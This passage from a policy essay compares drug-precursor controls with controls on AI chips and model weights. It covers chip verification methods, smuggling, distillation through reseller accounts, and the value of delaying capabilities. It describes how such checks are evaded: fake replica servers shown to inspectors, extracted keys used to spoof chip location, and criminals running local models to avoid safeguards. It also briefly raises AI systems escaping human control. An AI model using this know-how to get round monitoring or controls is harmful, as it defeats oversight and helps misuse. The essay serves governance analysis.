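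Attackers do not yet seem to have moved to downloaded models in large numbers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) found that criminals were investing in models they could run themselves to avoid the restrictions on commercial services, but these models still performed worse. In June, according to Lawfare, attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, though experts could use one to work faster. Kimi K3's one success in a simulated network attack a month later suggests that the protection provided by these limits is weakening.

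Restrictions can also drive away defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried to analyse a break-in to its systems by OpenAI's models in July, the safeguards on leading hosted models hindered it. Those models' developers could not tell whether the attack code came from a victim or an attacker. Lawfare reports that Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Lawful uses like this make it harder to treat downloading a model as a sign of bad intentions.

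### More methamphetamine, fewer laboratories

Drug statistics show how badly an overseer's usual measures can fail when producers adapt. Between 2014 and 2024, the amount of methamphetamine seized worldwide tripled, according to UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of the World Drug Report 2026. Over the same period, the reported amount of intercepted precursors fell by 85% and the number of dismantled laboratories by 94%.

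The authorities intercepted about 95% less precursor per kilogram of methamphetamine seized than they had ten years earlier, and they seized 50 times as much of the drug per laboratory dismantled. An official who looked only at precursors and laboratories might have wrongly concluded that production had collapsed.

UNODC gives three explanations: producers work on a larger scale, they have moved to countries with weaker controls, and governments have changed what they report. Some governments no longer count storage, packaging, tablet-making and chemical dumping sites as laboratories.

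Larger laboratories and a narrower definition can both explain why the laboratory count fell, but they explain less of the fall in precursors, since a large laboratory still needs chemicals for every kilogram it makes. Relocation could explain both declines. Producers' switch to unlisted chemicals may also have contributed, because customs officers have less reason to stop those. UNODC does not estimate how much each factor contributed.

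If relocation is a large part of the answer, the controls helped make their own success harder to measure. To calculate D, a researcher has to know how much production reappeared elsewhere, but it reappeared where the authorities find or record less of it. Seizures of the drug itself are an imperfect check, because they also depend on how hard the police look.

Authorities can still use precursor data to follow changes in recipe, even when they have a poor idea of total output. From 2014 to 2021, seizures pointed to growing use of chemicals related to P2P, the basis of an older recipe that Mexican producers had revived. Some of those chemicals then came under international control, and after 2022 producers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. These two made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024.

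### Limiting supply without losing track of it

A government can allow a sale on condition that it learns something about the buyer or the goods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten methods the United States could introduce within about a year to check on chips. The main options differ in what they reveal and in whose claims the government has to trust.

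| Measure | What it reveals | Whom the government must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Owners, addresses and stated purpose | The customer, and the company doing the checking | Staff time or a screening service |
| Usage reports from cloud companies | How much computing each customer used | The cloud company's records | Regular accounting; disclosure of commercial data |
| Chip register | Who should have each chip, and where | Owners and resellers in several countries | A secure database; more if officials examine chips |
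| Location verification | Whether a working chip is near a known server | The chip's security and the server operators | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year |

**Customer checks** are the most familiar control. A chip seller or cloud company asks who owns the customer, checks the names against government blacklists and considers whether the order fits the customer's business. Front companies can pass such checks, and a seller who wants the business has little reason to look closely, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest independent auditors. A check before a sale also reveals nothing about what happens to the chips later.

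Cloud companies can keep monitoring their customers after the first check. To run and bill their services, they already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this monitoring as usable now, and it doesn't require reading the customer's data. It doesn't cover chips that a company owns rather than rents, though. A customer can also divide work among several cloud companies, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud.

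**Usage reports** turn these records into an amount of computing:

operations = number of chips × top speed × share of top speed used × time

Avellar and Grunewald suggest reports twice a year, which would be often enough to notice a large training project but far too slow to help with an attack like the one in 2025.

The total also doesn't show what the customer was doing. Ansari cites software that distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even without disguise, false alarms could be a problem. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were undeclared training, and the software misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of those jobs and about 50 of the others.

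A chip register would list each chip's serial number and owner, so that officials could compare the list with the chips they find during visits. Visits are the most thorough check, but they need staff, and inspectors can be deceived. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers they had already sent to China.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send in a few randomly chosen chips within 24–48 hours, for example to a US embassy. A small sample would be enough to expose large-scale smuggling. At Megaspeed, where about 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, a request for ten random chips would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% were missing, the chance would be just 10%.

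The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. The burden on owners should be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 advanced chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

Location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow answer is ambiguous because either distance or network delays could have caused it.

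Developers have built a basic version of location verification for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it misses diversion during shipping. It also depends on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Still, the highest estimate of the yearly cost is only 0.5% of the $2.5 billion of chips in the Supermicro case. A bill that would require some form of location verification passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

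Avellar and Grunewald base their ratings on judgement rather than tests, and they accept that people can evade every measure. They recommend combining several, running location checks continuously and inspecting when something looks wrong. They also concede that some of the most worrying uses may need too little computing power to stand out.

### When evasion is easier to notice

Displacement can also help overseers, because people who evade a control often have to do something unusual, such as paying the high prices or placing the very large orders seen in the smuggling cases. Few customers in an open market would have reason to do either. But a suspicious order helps only if someone acts on it in time, and in both the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases the authorities suspect that large numbers of chips had already gone to China.

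Anthropic does not offer its hosted models in China, so developers there have used resellers who open accounts under false identities. This makes it harder to tell who is using a model. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second group of accounts, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Even so, the disguise often failed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the company used technical data attached to requests to identify individual researchers at DeepSeek. By September 2026, Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

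Anthropic even learned about people who had not tried to use its models. It reports that Moonshot AI passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, apparently without telling them. One of those customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person. DeepSeek also passed on requests to Claude from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency and from engineers building a system for a Chinese police force.

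This is good evidence that restricting access does not always leave a supplier ignorant. But Anthropic learned this only because its restrictions failed to keep the users out. If Moonshot had served its customers with its own model, as those customers expected, Anthropic would have known nothing about them. Anthropic's figures also cover only the accounts it discovered.

Overseers learn the most from displacement when the new route still runs through a company they can question, such as a reseller, a cloud company or a server maker. They learn the least when people make the input themselves or download it.

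Scher and Thiergart make a different argument for denial. If export controls keep most AI chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to cooperate for monitoring to work. They would track chips from the factory onwards, since few companies make them, rather than search for secret data centres, since developers can spread training over many sites. Both ideas depend on the supply chain staying narrow. An American register or location check would cover none of Huawei's chips without China's agreement.

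## How far the chemical evidence applies to AI

Most of the measured evidence on upstream controls comes from chemicals. How far it applies to AI depends on how closely the markets for chips and model weights resemble those for chemicals. Advanced chips are similar in several ways, since very few companies make them and buyers will pay well above the normal price. There is hardly any similarity for weights, because anyone with one copy can make another, and using a copy doesn't consume it.

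| Condition | Drug chemicals | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Few factories, many retailers | Similar: very few makers | Different: one holder until a leak or release, then anyone |
| Ready substitutes | Few for cocaine and heroin, several for methamphetamine | Partly similar: scarce Chinese chips, better training methods | Different: free open-weight models some months behind |
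| Ease of moving production | Easy for methamphetamine, harder for drugs made from crops | Similar to crops: factories are hard to move, though chips are easy to rent abroad | Different: anyone can copy them anywhere |
| Buyers' willingness to pay | High, but users cut back as prices rise | Similar: smuggled servers sell at a large premium | Different: a downloaded copy is free |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, with every batch | Different: a chip works for years | Different: never |
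| How fast the needed amount falls | Slowly, apart from changes of recipe | Different: roughly threefold a year for training | Different: one copy is enough |

### Where the comparison works

The chemical controls that worked best cut off a few large suppliers whom nobody could quickly replace. Chipmaking is closer to that situation than most chemical markets are, because some of its stages have only one to three suppliers and a rival industry would take many years to build.

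The comparison is weaker for buyers, because a company competing to build a leading model may cut back much less than drug users do when prices rise. A chip shortage may therefore lead to more smuggling and more investment in substitutes than a similar shortage of a chemical.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments could partly enforce limits on nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Their claim about AI seems too strong for training a leading model, which takes a huge number of chips, but it is right about running a finished one.

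The policy researcher Helen Toner makes the distinction more precise in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A policy with a frontier target concerns whichever models are the most advanced at the time, while one with a fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Chip controls are a realistic way to limit who reaches the frontier, because leading models keep needing enormous clusters, but a poor way to contain a fixed ability, which gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, not just enrichment plants.

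### Where it fails

A methamphetamine producer uses up ephedrine with every batch, so a control that cuts off supply stops production once stocks run out, however much the producer bought in earlier years. But chips keep working after they are used. If a company with 100,000 chips that normally buys 50,000 more each year lost access to new ones, it could still do all the computing it did before, but it couldn't expand its capacity.

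Model weights don't wear out, so a lapse in control is far more damaging than it is for chemicals. A chemical control that fails for a month gives producers roughly a month's extra supply, whereas copies of a model's weights may circulate permanently if its developer loses control of them for even an hour.

Unlike a stored chemical, a downloaded model can become more useful over time. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points to improvements outside the model that widen access to advanced abilities, and Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

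Drug harm rises roughly with the quantity people take, so halving the supply should prevent a large share of the overdoses. A grave attack with AI may take only one person and one capable model. Suppose 1,000 people have a dangerous model, and each has a 0.5% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack with it. The chance of at least one attack is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^1000 = 99%

A control that keeps the model from half of them lowers this chance only to 92%. If it keeps the model from nine in ten, the chance is still 39%. The expected number of attacks falls in proportion, from five to 2.5 or 0.5, so a partial control still has some value. But a displacement share of 50%, which would be a good result for a drug, would leave at least one catastrophe almost as likely as before. The drug comparison holds better for common crimes such as online fraud, where each extra offender adds a little harm.

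The computing power needed for a given AI ability also falls over time, whereas someone who keeps to the same recipe needs about as much ephedrine for a kilogram of methamphetamine this year as last year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More people can therefore afford a given ability each year, which the paper calls the access effect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained models with more computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020.

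The same improvements let a large developer get more out of its existing budget, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. The largest developers should therefore usually reach a dangerous ability before others do. This gives governments some warning that they don't get with a new drug recipe, which the authorities may discover only after producers have adopted it.

The leaders' advantage matters less for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program adds almost nothing and smaller developers catch up. If some kind of attack has a similar ceiling, a leading company's better model may offer little protection against it, although the company could still run more copies in defence.

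### Whom a control stops

Attackers have very different resources, so the table separates them into four groups. It assumes that each group wants a leading model it can run without supervision.

| Actor | Chip controls | Secrecy of weights | Once someone publishes similar weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Delay: they can smuggle, rent or make chips | Delay: they can train a model or steal one | Neither control stops them |
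| Companies | Delay: they can rent chips or find better methods | Delay: they can train a model or distil one | Neither control stops them |
| Organised criminals | Little direct effect: they need few chips | Stops most of them | Neither control stops them |
| Individuals | Little direct effect: they need few chips | Stops nearly all of them | Neither control stops them |

Secrecy can stop criminals and individuals but only delay states and companies. A criminal group can't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and few could steal weights from a well-defended developer. Criminals can still misuse a hosted model through a false account, but the developer has some chance of noticing.

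Secrecy only delays other companies, and this protection ends when one of them catches up and publishes its weights. An individual can then download the model and run it on a few bought or rented chips. Toner says export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from putting eight graphics processors in a basement. The controls may still help indirectly by delaying when a foreign developer has a dangerous model to publish. How long individuals must wait for such a model depends on how soon a developer willing to publish builds one, not on how easily they can get chips.

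Chemical controls had a similar gap. Limits on cold medicine stopped many small methamphetamine producers but not the users, who could buy imports. Like those users, someone who downloads a model doesn't need to know how to make one.

A delay can also be more useful against a state than against a terrorist group. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a small lead can bring outsized rewards in direct competition. A government that wants its armed forces to stay ahead of a rival's may be satisfied if the rival's AI stays behind its own. A terrorist group only needs a model good enough for its attack, and a year-old model may suffice.

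Controls built into the chips would face the same division. Aarne and Petrie expect that evading rules on training would require tampering with many chips, while getting a powerful model out of the controlled system might require tampering with only one.

### What a delay is worth

If a control can only delay an ability, its value has two parts: the harm it prevents during the delay, and the reduction in later harm if people use the time to improve their defences. Subtracting the costs gives:

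value of delay = harm avoided during the delay + reduction in later harm − cost of the control − cost of preparing

Suppose a new model would let criminals commit an extra $1 billion of fraud every year. It would also let them break into 1,000 hospitals that run outdated systems. They would attack each hospital once, soon after getting the model, and cause $10 million of damage at each. A control would keep the model from them for a year and cost lawful users $0.8 billion. Repairing the systems at 800 of the hospitals during that year would cost another $1.2 billion.

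| One-year delay | No preparation | 800 hospitals repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud avoided during the year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Hospital damage avoided later | 0 | $8 billion |
| Cost to lawful users | −$0.8 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Cost of repairs | 0 | −$1.2 billion |
| Net value | $0.2 billion | $7 billion |

Without preparation, the criminals do the same $10 billion of damage to hospitals a year later. The benefit of that delay barely exceeds the control's cost to lawful users.

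The $7 billion comes from the delay and the repairs together. If the hospitals could have finished the repairs without a control before the criminals reached them, the delay would again be worth only $0.2 billion. A delay is most valuable when defenders need the time and use it.

Disrupting a drug market brings less of this second benefit. A shortage spares people harm while it lasts, and some may enter treatment or never start using, but when the drug returns, a dose is about as dangerous as before. A hospital that has repaired its systems stays harder to attack, at least with the same methods. So a disruption of a year or two, typical for methamphetamine, could in principle achieve more with AI than with drugs.

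### Using the time

Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Limited restrictions can lengthen it by delaying wide availability. Better forecasting can also give defenders more time by letting them start work before the ability appears.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the possible preparations by the stage at which they reduce harm. To prepare for a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick employees into giving up passwords, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails and restrict access to sensitive files (defence), or plant false documents among the real ones so that a theft does less damage (remedy). None of these measures depends on knowing which model the criminal used or where it came from.

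The work won't happen just because there is time for it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to AI with China's "zero Covid" policy. China largely kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were less potent than Western ones and too few elderly people took them. When the restrictions ended, a great many people died.

For cyberattacks, the counterparts of the Chinese elderly are poorly defended hospitals, water companies and port authorities. Besides access to a powerful model, they need tools that work with their equipment and people who can install those tools. Ee and Kraprayoon cite an American government programme spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and fixing flaws in hospital systems. They want similar efforts for other essential services, starting with those whose failure would do the most damage.

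There is little time for this kind of work. Open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by a few months, which AISI describes as time to prepare, but Ee and Kraprayoon note that training skilled staff could take years. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. But Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that the models released since April 2026 have made finding flaws much faster without speeding up fixes to the same degree.

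In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to act. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought powerful cyber abilities could be restricted to well-meaning users. If that is right, part of the buffer was already gone.

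Preparation also affects how long a control should last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the same model can be too dangerous to release in one society and acceptable in another, depending on how well each can absorb the harm. A government could therefore tie the end of a restriction to progress on defences, such as the share of hospitals repaired, instead of to a date or an amount of computing.

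### Doubts about adaptation

There is little evidence that adaptation works against advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour this approach, cite the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and defenders responded with better software, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws rather than by restricting computers. This history is encouraging, but the defences came after the attacks, which would be too late if the first attack were catastrophic.

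Some abilities may favour the attacker even if the defender has a better model. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts how proteins behave might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They want governments to watch for such abilities and prepare ways to restrict them early. Delaying the spread of these abilities does little good beyond preventing harm while the delay lasts, so there is a stronger case for strict controls and a greater need to keep them in place.

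The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that whether a technology favours attack or defence depends on who is fighting whom and over what, and that a defence against one enemy can make another more dangerous. In its invented example, a country walls itself off from an invader. A third country had held back from using biological weapons because the disease might spread to its own people, and the wall removes that fear. The example is contrived, but the point applies to real choices. If banks improve their defences and hospitals don't, criminals may attack more hospitals, which would be another case of displacement.

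Toner also acknowledges that if AI advances very fast, several dangers could arrive at once and each buffer might be too short. She doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

The chemical evidence may apply more directly to biological attacks, because they still require physical materials. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could block an attack even if the knowledge is widespread. These are upstream controls on physical goods, some of which an attacker would use up. As with drug precursors, the controls could displace purchases, in this case to sellers that don't check orders or to machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Still, they would burden far fewer people than a restriction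 on general-purpose AI.

### Costs to lawful users, allies and defenders

The cold medicine laws restricted one kind of product, but a restriction on a general-purpose model can interrupt almost any kind of work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their operations stopped in the middle of tasks and usually had no contractual remedy.

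Narrower restrictions also have drawbacks. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses may hinder a bioterrorist, but Bernardi and colleagues note that it may also hinder students and scientists working to combat disease. Restricting a model to selected partners delays its benefits for everyone else. It also makes the developer's claims about the model harder to check, as Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge, so the public may struggle to judge whether the restriction was necessary.

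Allies may lose a model they use for defence while attackers keep theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski think much routine security work doesn't need the best model, so the loss would be partial. It could still be expensive. They cite an IBM study in which organisations that extensively used AI and automation for security saved over $2 million per breach on average, though such organisations may be better run in other ways.

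CEPA's *Cybersecurity* concludes that restrictions at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage. This treats delay as a small benefit, but the hospital example suggests it can be a large one if defenders can make their repairs during the year. A restriction that also takes the model away from defenders could burden lawful users and leave the hospitals unrepaired.

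Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on computing could also threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever decides who can use computing power. They would use such controls only for dangers serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

These costs tend to grow if a government tries to contain a fixed ability indefinitely. Kapoor and Narayanan expect containment to require licences for new models and limits on open weights, and perhaps on what researchers may publish, because each year more people could reproduce the ability. Meanwhile, the benefit shrinks as defenders finish the most useful repairs. In the hospital example, a second year of delay would avoid another $1 billion of fraud and let the last 200 hospitals make $0.3 billion of repairs that would prevent $2 billion of damage. If the control still cost lawful users $0.8 billion, the second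 year would be worth $1.9 billion, compared with $7 billion for the first. If that cost tripled because the control had to cover many more people, the second year would be worth only $0.3 billion.
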